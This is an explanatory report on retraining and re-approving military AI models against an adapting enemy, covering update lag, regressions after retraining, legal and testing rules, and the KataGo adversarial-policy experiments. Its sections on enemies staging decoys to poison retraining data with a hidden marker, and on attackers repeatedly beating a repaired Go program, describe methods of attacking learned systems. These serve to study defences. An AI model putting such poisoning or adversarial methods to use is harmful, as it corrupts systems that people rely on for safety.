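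In Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), Colonel Joshua Koslov, then the wing's commander, set a goal of delivering an update within three hours of detecting a new threat. The Air Force had previously updated F-15s and B-52s every three months, but those updates were full revisions, much larger than the three-hour update for a single urgent threat. Koslov acknowledged that units could not yet send terabytes of data from the front that quickly. The wing was still looking for ways to automate the work in December 2024, when its next commander, Larry Fenner, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* that he was "not sold yet" on the tools he had seen.

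A corrected file can be ready in time and still not get installed. At a Red Flag exercise, a unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that was missing from their files. The wing sent a corrected file in time for the next mission, but nobody in the unit knew about it, so the crews flew without it and lost again. They loaded the file before the following mission and survived. Koslov told C4ISRNET (2023) that the Air Force needs to track "who has data and who doesn't". Loading a file need not take long. An older U.S. Air Force instruction for the 8th Fighter Wing set a target of two hours from notification to the first reprogrammed aircraft.

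The wing has tested a faster process for wartime. Specialists use a risk matrix to judge the risk of releasing a file sooner, and commanders decide whether to accept that risk.

A signal library has two advantages over a neural network. A receiver that finds no match in the library can immediately report an unknown signal, whereas a neural network trained to detect mines may label a wedge-shaped mine as a rock. A specialist can also add one entry to the library without changing the others, while retraining alters parameters that the network uses for every kind of target. An armed force should therefore not expect to retrain a detector as quickly as it can correct one entry in a mission data file.

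### Mean Time to Effect

In July 2026 the US Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, introduced a measure of the whole process, Mean Time to Effect, in its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* defines it as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response, such as a software update, a new tactic or a change in training.

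The strategy divides this time into five stages, known as the Bits2Effects Cycle. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* lists them as collecting the data, transporting them, classifying them and controlling access, developing a response, and testing and using it. Each stage depends on the one before, so officials can use the breakdown to find the bottleneck. If the stages took 1, 9, 12, 4 and 6 days, buying faster computers to halve development time would save two days, while halving classification time would save six.

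The department also planned a new AI War Council by the end of 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to ‘out-learn and out-fight any* (2026), the council is to approve in advance certain wartime changes to the rules on sharing and classifying data and on deploying AI. Advance approval could shorten the waits in the middle and at the end of the cycle.

An average update time can hide long delays in the updates that matter most. If five minor updates take 4 days each and an urgent one takes 100, the mean is 20 days. The measurement also starts when data is captured, so it leaves out the weeks when an enemy is laying a new mine that no drone has yet passed over. A short update time also does not show that the response worked. The Navy openly accepts some of this risk, stating in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect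 alignment".

Domino presents Project AMMO as an example of a lower Mean Time to Effect. But its six-day figures are for retraining and deployment, so they may not include the time spent transporting, classifying and labelling data.

### How much of the time a model is current

A simple calculation shows why the missing stages matter. If the enemy changes tactics every E days and the update lag is U days, the model is out of date for the first U days after each change and current for the rest:

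Share of time current = 1 − U ÷ E, or zero if U is greater than E

If the enemy changes tactics every six weeks, E is 42 days. With the old lag of six months, about 180 days, the share is zero, because each correction arrives after the enemy has changed tactics again. With a lag of 6 days, the share is 1 − 6 ÷ 42, or about 86%.

But the 6 days cover only the work done after somebody notices the problem. In the earlier example, with ten confirmed cases a week, noticing it took seven weeks. Adding those 49 days raises the lag to 55 days, and the share returns to zero. Even instant retraining would not help, because detection alone takes longer than the enemy's cycle.

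| Days to detect the change | Days to retrain and deliver | Update lag | Share of time current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 6 | 55 | 0% |
| 14 | 6 | 20 | 52% |
| 14 | 1 | 15 | 64% |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 69% |

A force that takes 14 days to detect a change saves more time by halving that delay than by cutting retraining from six days to one. Detection can take much less than seven weeks if the evidence is obvious, such as a diver's photograph of an unfamiliar mine.

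The formula assumes that the enemy changes tactics at regular intervals. If changes come at random, every 42 days on average, the share becomes e^(−U/E), where e is about 2.718. A lag of 6 days then gives 87%, and a lag of 55 days gives 27% instead of zero, because some tactics last long enough for the correction to be useful.

It also treats an outdated model as useless, which is usually too pessimistic. In the earlier camouflage example, recall fell from 90% to 45%. If every new tactic causes the same drop and every update fully reverses it, average recall is about 84% with a 6-day lag (0.857 × 90% + 0.143 × 45%). With a 180-day lag, recall stays at 45%.

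Other assumptions make the result too optimistic. The formula assumes that each update works, breaks nothing else and reaches every vehicle at once. It also assumes that the enemy changes tactics on the same schedule however quickly the force responds, but a fast correction may prompt the enemy to change sooner. On the other hand, a late update still has some value if part of the enemy's force is using the old tactic or later returns to it.

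### Where to retrain

Most of the examples so far depend on a central site. It has the specialists and the large computers, and it can combine data from many units, so a recording from one F-35 can lead to a correction for bombers as well. Testers also have fewer versions to check. Koslov preferred this arrangement even for a war across the Pacific, because he did not want to scatter scarce experts over remote islands. But a central site relies on long-distance links that an enemy can jam, and in a crisis its staff have to decide which requests come first.

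Retraining a model near the front avoids much of the transport. In the hypothetical 32-day cycle above, transport and classification took 21 days. If a drone records a new mine on the day it appears, and a team aboard ship can skip those stages and do the remaining work there, the lag falls to 11 days. Against an enemy who changes tactics every 42 days, the model would then be current 74% of the time instead of 24%. The team could also adapt the detector to the local seabed.

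However, a ship has fewer examples, a smaller computer and perhaps no expert to notice a bad label. If ten ships each retrain once a week, they produce ten new versions a week to test, and a lesson learned aboard one ship does not help the others until somebody shares the data. The Navy wants to run language models aboard ships when communications fail, but running a finished model takes far less computing power and expertise than retraining one safely.

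Learning during use would shorten the lag further, because the model would adjust its own parameters as new data came in, but correct labels would be hard to find. If the mine detector trained on its own answers, it would label four wedges in five harmless and learn to miss them more consistently. An enemy could also feed it misleading examples, and every drone would soon be running a different, untested version. In 2023 Koslov called equipment that reprograms itself at the front "pretty far away" and expected to need a person in the process until then.

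A force can divide the work to reduce these risks. Crews near the front can collect images, confirm what they show and adjust alarm thresholds, while a central site retrains the model for everyone. If a drone learns during use, it can update a second copy of the model that has no control over alarms or weapons. Developers can then compare the copy with the fielded model on confirmed cases before letting the copy replace it.

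## How an update can add new faults or be beaten again

The formula for how long a model stays current holds only if each update works and breaks nothing else. But a retrained model may get images wrong that the earlier version got right, and an enemy can start looking for a way around the repair as soon as it is deployed.

### Regressions behind a better score

Suppose retraining raises a detector's accuracy on 1,000 test images from 90% to 93%. The new version still gets 70 images wrong, and 40 of those are regressions, meaning the old version got them right.

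| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 70 errors and introduced 40, but the accuracy figure shows only the net gain of 30. If the 40 new errors are spread across many kinds of lorry, they will probably do little harm. But suppose the test set contains 45 images of one rocket launcher in snow, the old version recognised all of them, and all 40 new errors are among them. Recall for that launcher in snow would then fall from 100% to 11%, even though the overall score improved.

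Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right = 860 ÷ 900 = 95.6%

They tested two common types of classifier on civilian data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained each classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Every replacement performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the replacement failed on six in ten of the cases its predecessor had got right. Compatibility should be higher for a detector retrained on a slightly larger collection, because the increase in this test was so large.

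Ordinary training takes no account of which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second penalty:

New loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the examples the old version got right

Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of error, and λ sets how much extra weight regressions receive. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility by giving up little accuracy, but high compatibility required giving up more. Developers can instead train the new version to imitate the old one, but it then also copies the old version's mistakes.

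### Why a network forgets

Regressions are especially likely when developers retrain a model on recent data alone. Suppose a force takes a tank detector trained on summer images and retrains it only on winter ones. The training program changes the parameters to reduce error on the winter images, but those changes can make the detector less accurate in summer, because summer accuracy depends on many of the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A force may not notice it until the season changes or the enemy returns to an old tactic.

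Keeping old images in the training set, as the navy did with its Mantas, limits forgetting but takes more computing. Suppose a force collects 10,000 images a month and retrains monthly, with one pass through the training set each time. Over a year, it would process 120,000 images if it trained only on new ones and 780,000 if it trained on the whole collection every month. Keeping 1,000 images from each earlier month would reduce the larger total to 186,000, but a sample that small may leave out rare targets.

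Some old images also have labels that are now misleading. If the enemy has begun to carry drone crews in delivery vans, training on thousands of old van pictures labelled "harmless" will push the model back towards treating vans as harmless when that is no longer safe. Developers have to relabel or remove those images before using the archive again.

### Crews who know the old version's mistakes

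An experienced crew can get better results from a detector than its accuracy suggests, because they know when to doubt it. A mine-hunting crew may have learned that their software misses mines among sand ripples, so they always send a camera there. If an update fixes that fault but makes the software miss mines on gravel, the crew will keep checking the ripples and trusting the software on gravel.

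Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with online workers, who judged whether 150 objects were defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the computer find the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers made money only by learning where Marvin failed.

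After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. Some of these workers got an update that erred only on some of the objects Marvin had misjudged before, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. Others got an update that erred on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. Until they learned the new pattern of errors, they did worse than workers who kept the 80% version.

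The experiment's payments show how this can happen. Out of 100 objects, a worker who knows Marvin's old errors perfectly accepts the 80 correct answers and earns 320 cents. Suppose the updated Marvin makes 15 errors and 10 of them fall among the 80 objects that the worker still accepts:

70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents

The workers saw the result of each decision at once. A mine-hunting crew has to wait for a dive and never hears about most missed mines, so it would probably take much longer to adjust. The navy can help by showing the crew examples of the regressions before the next mission. It should also check the crew's alarm threshold, because a confidence score of 80% may not mean the same thing in the new version.

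*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user's experience. In one dataset, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9% for one group of users but worsened it by 20.7% for another. Personalized versions would also be awkward for an armed force because it would have more models to test and its crew members move between posts.

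### Field data that the enemy has arranged

An enemy who expects a force to retrain its model on field data can influence the next version without breaking into a computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, warns that camouflage and deception can poison training data and labels, including when a system is retrained after entering service. For example, an enemy might display decoys with a distinctive marking until the model learns that the marking means "decoy", then paint it on real launchers. Checking the training labels would not expose the deception, because every label would be correct.

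The enemy has to guess which images the force will use, and decoys cost money. But a small batch of new images is easy to influence, especially if developers give it extra weight. The developers in the earlier mine example mixed 500 new images with 10,000 old ones. If the enemy had staged 50 of the new images, those 50 would make up about 0.5% of the examples. Drawing each new image ten times as often would raise the staged images' share to 3.3%.

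Checking where data came from limits the danger. In *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, Blake recommends validating data wherever they enter or leave a system. Blake is chief architect at Owl Cyber Defense and promotes a type of product that does this by enforcing correct formats and accepted ranges of values. Such checks can stop a corrupted file but not a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

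A fuller record would list each image's sensor, time and place, and who labelled it. Developers could then reject images from unknown sources and limit how many come from any one place or day. If the force later discovers a deception at one site, developers could remove every image from that site and retrain the system. They could not tell from the record whether a scene was staged, so important labels also need outside evidence, such as a diver's inspection or captured equipment. The National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every hidden trigger, so it emphasises denying the enemy access to data and monitoring the system in use.

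### Repairing KataGo

The fullest public experiment on repairing a learned system against an adaptive opponent involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see the copy's output for any position but could not read its parameters.

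Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead), and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play better than any human. The attacker played poorly in general and lost to amateurs.

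In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer. The table includes two results at higher and lower search settings because the attackers generally won less often when KataGo examined more positions before each move. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work.

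| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring examples | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further examples | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
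| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, so the repair worked against the attack that prompted it. The new attacks often took little computing. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. However, it won only 4% of games at the higher search setting, which shows that the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat.

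Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with changes in its size or the stones inside it. A human player can handle all these variations in much the same way. KataGo learned to counter the examples in its training but did not reliably learn to recognise the general danger. A detector retrained on one pattern of camouflage netting might likewise fail on the next. *Position* (2025), a review of defences for machine-learning models, describes a similar cycle in which researchers counter one method of attack and others then find a new one.

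The nine-round experiment also supports keeping old examples. Only 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, and in the rest it played itself to preserve its general skill. Its training data included games from every earlier round, and each new version usually beat all the earlier attackers. The attackers kept no data from earlier rounds but could still beat older versions of KataGo, so discarding old data does not always make a model lose earlier skills.

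These results describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 after months of studying it, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage. He had noticed that KataGo avoids desperate risks even when it is behind. His win suggests that a well-prepared opponent can learn useful things about a program without playing it millions of times, though three games with a head start do not show that he found a fault like the ring.

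*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest in which AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight rounds. Some defences held, but attackers kept breaking others. In rounds five and six, the attackers began to target the new defences themselves. The study ran the contest only once for each robot, so the pattern might differ in another run.

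### What carries over to war

Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while they practised against it, and they knew the result of every game. An army usually has neither advantage. If a drone flies past a camouflaged vehicle, the vehicle's crew cannot tell whether the netting fooled the software, the battery ran low or the operator chose another target. Each trial also risks lives and equipment, and an attack that works in software may be impossible to build with paint and metal. The KataGo win rates therefore don't indicate how often an enemy would beat a military detector.

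The comparison is closer if the enemy obtains a copy of the model, for example from a drone that crashes intact. Soldiers could then test thousands of disguises on a computer and build only the best. Even a related model might help, such as the public pretrained model that developers used to build the fielded one. The original ring attacker beat the vision transformer in 2.5% of games without any further training. Human experts also learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand, so an enemy who finds one general weakness may be able to teach troops who know nothing about AI to exploit it.

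KataGo's developer also had advantages that an armed force lacks. The program can play itself as often as needed, and the result of each game is known for certain, while a navy may have only a few hundred images of a new mine. The rules of Go do not change, so what the program has already learned stays correct.

Updating a model can still slow down an enemy who has a copy. Each repair in the nine rounds largely defeated the attacker that had prompted it, and training new attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. If the enemy has to capture another drone and repeat its experiments after every update, even a partial repair may help the defender for several weeks.

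### When repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a mathematical account of retraining a model when people react to it. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The theory uses these terms:

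- θ is the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people react to that model.
- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The theory measures the movement by the smallest average distance that data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
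- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so the data clearly favour one set of parameters.

Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models can be at most βεd ÷ γ apart. Taking the stable model as one of the pair gives:

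New distance from stable model ≤ (εβ ÷ γ) × old distance

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single stable model only if ε is smaller than γ/β, which makes the multiplier less than 1.

Suppose, for example, that a navy centres its mine search on a depth of θ metres and resets θ after each operation to the average depth of the mines it found. The enemy responds by laying mines at an average depth of 60 − εθ metres. With a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the limit for ε is 1. Each case in the table starts at 32 metres.

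| Enemy's reaction | First search | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 32 m | 44 m | 38 m | 41 m | 39.5 m |
| ε = 1 | 32 m | 28 m | 32 m | 28 m | 32 m |
| ε = 1.2 | 32 m | 21.6 m | 34.1 m | 19.1 m | 37.1 m |

With the weakest reaction, the search settles at 40 metres. At ε = 1 it alternates between two depths forever, and at 1.2 the swings grow. A stable model may not be the best one, because a different model might lead people to behave more predictably. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with one further condition on the loss, the stable and best models are close together when ε is small compared with γ.

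A deep network breaks the assumption about γ because its loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Very different sets of parameters can also perform equally well, so the data do not determine a single best set. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by relying on convexity in the model's predictions, with a different definition of sensitivity. Retraining can still work when an assumption is broken, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee no longer holds.

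A hostile army breaks other assumptions of the theory. A given model is supposed to produce the same data whenever it is in use, but an army learns, buys new equipment and may prepare a deception for the next retraining. It can also react abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome flips once the model's parameter θ crosses a threshold, so retraining alternates between two values of θ forever. An enemy who abandons one type of mine as soon as the navy can find it could have a similar effect. The navy's data are also incomplete, because the average leaves out mines that it never finds.

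*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes one of these assumptions by letting part of the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. If a share α of the data does not react to the model, the limit on ε rises to γ ÷ ((1 − α)β), which is double the original limit when α is one half. But the stable model moves as outside conditions change, so the force has to keep retraining to follow it.

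According to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), releasing a model after every small change works well when people react weakly to it. When they react more strongly, collecting more data before each release reaches a stable model faster. Both results require ε to be below γ/β, so they may not hold against an army, but they are a reason to doubt that the shortest update lag is always best.

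## Testing and approving each update

A test result is direct evidence only about the version tested. Retraining a mine detector can change all of its parameters, so old results become weaker evidence about the current version with each update, even if each change is small.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind a decision to rely on a system as an assurance case with three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument is the reason the evidence supports the claims. For the first version of the mine detector, the argument is short because the navy fields the same model it tested. Relying on those results for the second version also requires assuming that retraining did not harm the behaviour testers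 had checked.

Repeating every test for every version soon becomes impossible. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that a dangerous failure occurs in fewer than 1% of surveys. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n surveys without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, so they need enough surveys to bring this down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299 surveys without a failure

At ten surveys a day, this takes 30 days. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 surveys, or about 300 days. A navy that updates its detector every few weeks has to decide which old evidence still counts and which tests to repeat.

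### A graded procedure

The navy can save time by matching the tests to the change. The table grades five possible changes to the mine detector.

| Change | What remains useful from earlier tests | What the navy should do |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | The model's scores for every stored image | Recalculate recall and false alarms from those scores |
| Retraining on more images of known mines | The stored test images, but not the old results | Rerun all fixed tests, then try the update on a few drones |
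| Retraining to add a new type of mine | The same | Also test the new mine and try hostile inputs |
| New network or pretrained model | The same | Treat it as a new system |
| Same model, but no person checks its alarms | The accuracy results | Seek a new approval for the new use |

The amount of altered code is a poor guide to the grade, as Skeel's account of the incomplete Patriot fix suggests.

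For the fixed tests, testers run the old and new versions on the same stored images and list the regressions. If they compare each version only with the one before, they can miss a slow decline. If a navy accepts a loss of one percentage point of recall per update, recall could fall from 90% to 80% in ten updates without a failed test. The navy can prevent this by also comparing each version with the last one that completed a full sea trial.

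A fixed test also becomes easier to pass as developers reuse it. Suppose they train 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and submit the one that scores best on 100 images. Chance moves a typical score by about three points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95%. Testers therefore need to keep a second set of images hidden from developers and use it only for the final decision.

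The stored images may not include any wedge-shaped mines, so testers have to hold back some of the new images. If they hold back 100 of the 500 and the detector finds the mine in 85, its true recall is probably between 78% and 92%. The uncertainty is much greater if those 100 images show only five mines from different angles, because the detector may find or miss a given mine in every image of it.

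Next, a team playing the enemy tries to defeat the new version with variations on the new tactic, like those that beat the repaired KataGo. The team could half-bury a wedge in sand or change its angles, first in simulated sonar images and then with dummies in the water. Testers should record how much effort each success took. If the team finds nothing in two days, the test shows only that the detector withstood two days of attempts, but that may be enough for a model the navy expects to replace in six weeks.

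The navy then installs the update on, say, three of its 60 drones, preferably in different waters. At first, the new version can run alongside the old one while crews act only on the old one's alarms. A small release reveals common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. A fault that affects one survey in 200 has only a 14% chance of appearing in 30 surveys (1 − 0.995³⁰). A 95% chance would take about 600 surveys. Meanwhile, the fault can't affect the other 57 drones.

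Before this trial, the navy should write down which results would lead it to extend the release and which would lead it to roll back. Rolling back would return it to a version that finds only one wedge in five. As a compromise, the navy could run both versions and investigate alarms from either, though this would mean more false alarms.

### What American and British rules require

The main American rules for weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as a drone that only searches for mines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines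 sensor data and selects targets.

After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires the military to test any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's director of operational testing has wide discretion over how much testing is appropriate. A new operating state (searching, tracking or attacking, for example) needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean repeating operational tests of the whole system.

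Retraining can change which objects the weapon attacks without changing any of these states, so testers who looked only for new states could miss the most important effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the rule more broadly, giving machine learning as an example of something that can change a weapon's operating state and so require it to be tested again.

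A new enemy tactic can also trigger tests, even if the software has not changed, because the service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings. For systems that use AI, the directive treats the ability to update quickly as part of safety by requiring testers to confirm that the military can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks, probably including Patriot batteries. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but this waiver does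 not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver.

The 2023 text requires slightly less of testing than its predecessor did. In an annotated copy published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre noted that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected against an adaptive enemy, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

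The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered another update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August, and no revised text appears to have become public since. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems, including methods for keeping high-security systems reliable after they enter service.

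A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If an update later fails, investigators can use the records to find other software from the same source.

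These rules depend on people to carry them out. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after fielding. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. The office that helps teach staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

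On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and can grant temporary approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The department's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars repeated safety reviews of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A retrained model is arguably a new configuration, but a service in a hurry might treat it as the same weapon with better software. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that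 Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

Britain's rules on dependable military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), set the standard as "appropriate human oversight" in their November 2024 version, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. An update can weaken oversight even if the operator's screen and duties stay the same, because the operator knows the old version's mistakes but not the new one's. Tests of an update should therefore include operators as well as the software.

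### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new". In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as new if a state modifies it after an earlier review. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

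Lawyers disagree about whether retraining is a modification that requires a new legal review. On a narrow view, a new review is necessary only if the change alters what the weapon does or the harm it causes. On this view, a missile that recognises the same tanks more reliably in snow is still the same weapon, and a full review of every monthly update would keep the less accurate version in service longer.

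Retraining can change the behaviour that made an autonomous weapon lawful. The legality of a bullet depends largely on the wound it causes, which a factory can keep constant. An autonomous weapon also has to distinguish military targets from civilians, an ability that depends on parameters changed by retraining. A retrained version that finds more tanks might also mistake more farm vehicles for tanks, and reviewers who relied on the earlier test results would not know.

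A practical compromise is for the first review to set limits, such as permitted targets, places of use and a maximum false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles. Lawyers would then see the test results for each update but repeat the full review only if the update went outside those limits. The delivery vans would need a new review even on the narrow view, because training a weapon to treat some vans as carrying drone crews adds a type of target that looks exactly like a civilian vehicle.

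A weapon that learns during use is harder to fit into this system because its behaviour changes without anyone deciding to adopt a new version. Keeping its parameters fixed between approved updates would give lawyers and testers a definite version to examine.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

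The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and assesses the benefits and risks. The plan has to be specific, so a manufacturer might get approval to retrain a program for a new model of scanner if accuracy stays above a stated level, but not to improve the program in general.

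For a mine detector, a plan could allow developers to retrain the same network to find new shapes of seabed mine. It might require at least 80% recall on each new mine, a drop of no more than two percentage points in recall on any old one, and a trial on three drones before wider release. Using a different sonar, switching to a new pretrained model, or no longer having people check the alarms would need separate approval.

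A medical manufacturer can plan for a new scanner because it usually knows that one is coming. A navy does not know what the next mine will look like, and the enemy will try to choose something the plan did not anticipate. But the plan does not need to predict the mine's exact shape. Approval can cover a method for updating the system to handle mines that look different, along with the tests each update must pass. The same approach could cover new camouflage on a tank.

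Advance approval works less well when an enemy starts using a familiar object in a new way. No plan should give developers advance permission to add delivery vans to a weapon's targets, because the decision depends on how many of the vans are civilian and what other evidence would identify the military ones. Officials could still agree in advance who would decide and how quickly.

Test data are the other weak point. Hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy or a later scan, but a navy may have confirmed images of only a few new mines. If the plan requires 300 images, the enemy may change mines again before the navy collects them. With only 30, a faulty update can pass by luck, and the enemy may have staged some of the images. A plan could allow a temporary release with human checks after a small number of images, then require more for permanent approval.

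Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review only for updates that fall outside the earlier approval, so officials could similarly define that approval as a range of future changes with a test for each. They would have to describe the range precisely, because an approval for "improved target recognition" could cover almost anything.

### The dispute over speed

The Department of War (2026) argued for speed in its AI strategy of 9 January. The strategy treats slow adoption as riskier than "imperfect alignment", a position that the Navy repeated in July. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and restrictions on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. The department also wants feedback from operators within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

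One argument for this approach is that delay can also harm people. The old model was tested before the enemy changed tactics, so keeping it in service is a risk too. Suppose that, because of new camouflage, a detector now finds only 45% of targets. A retrained version should find 85%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has a serious fault and finds only 20%. The enemy has ten targets a day in the area, and full testing takes 20 days.

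Wait for full testing: 200 × 45% = 90 targets found

Release at once: 200 × (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20%) = 144 targets found

Releasing the update at once finds far more targets on average. But if a two-day test can catch the fault, the force can keep the old version whenever the new one fails:

Test for two days: 20 × 45% + 180 × (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45%) ≈ 148 targets found

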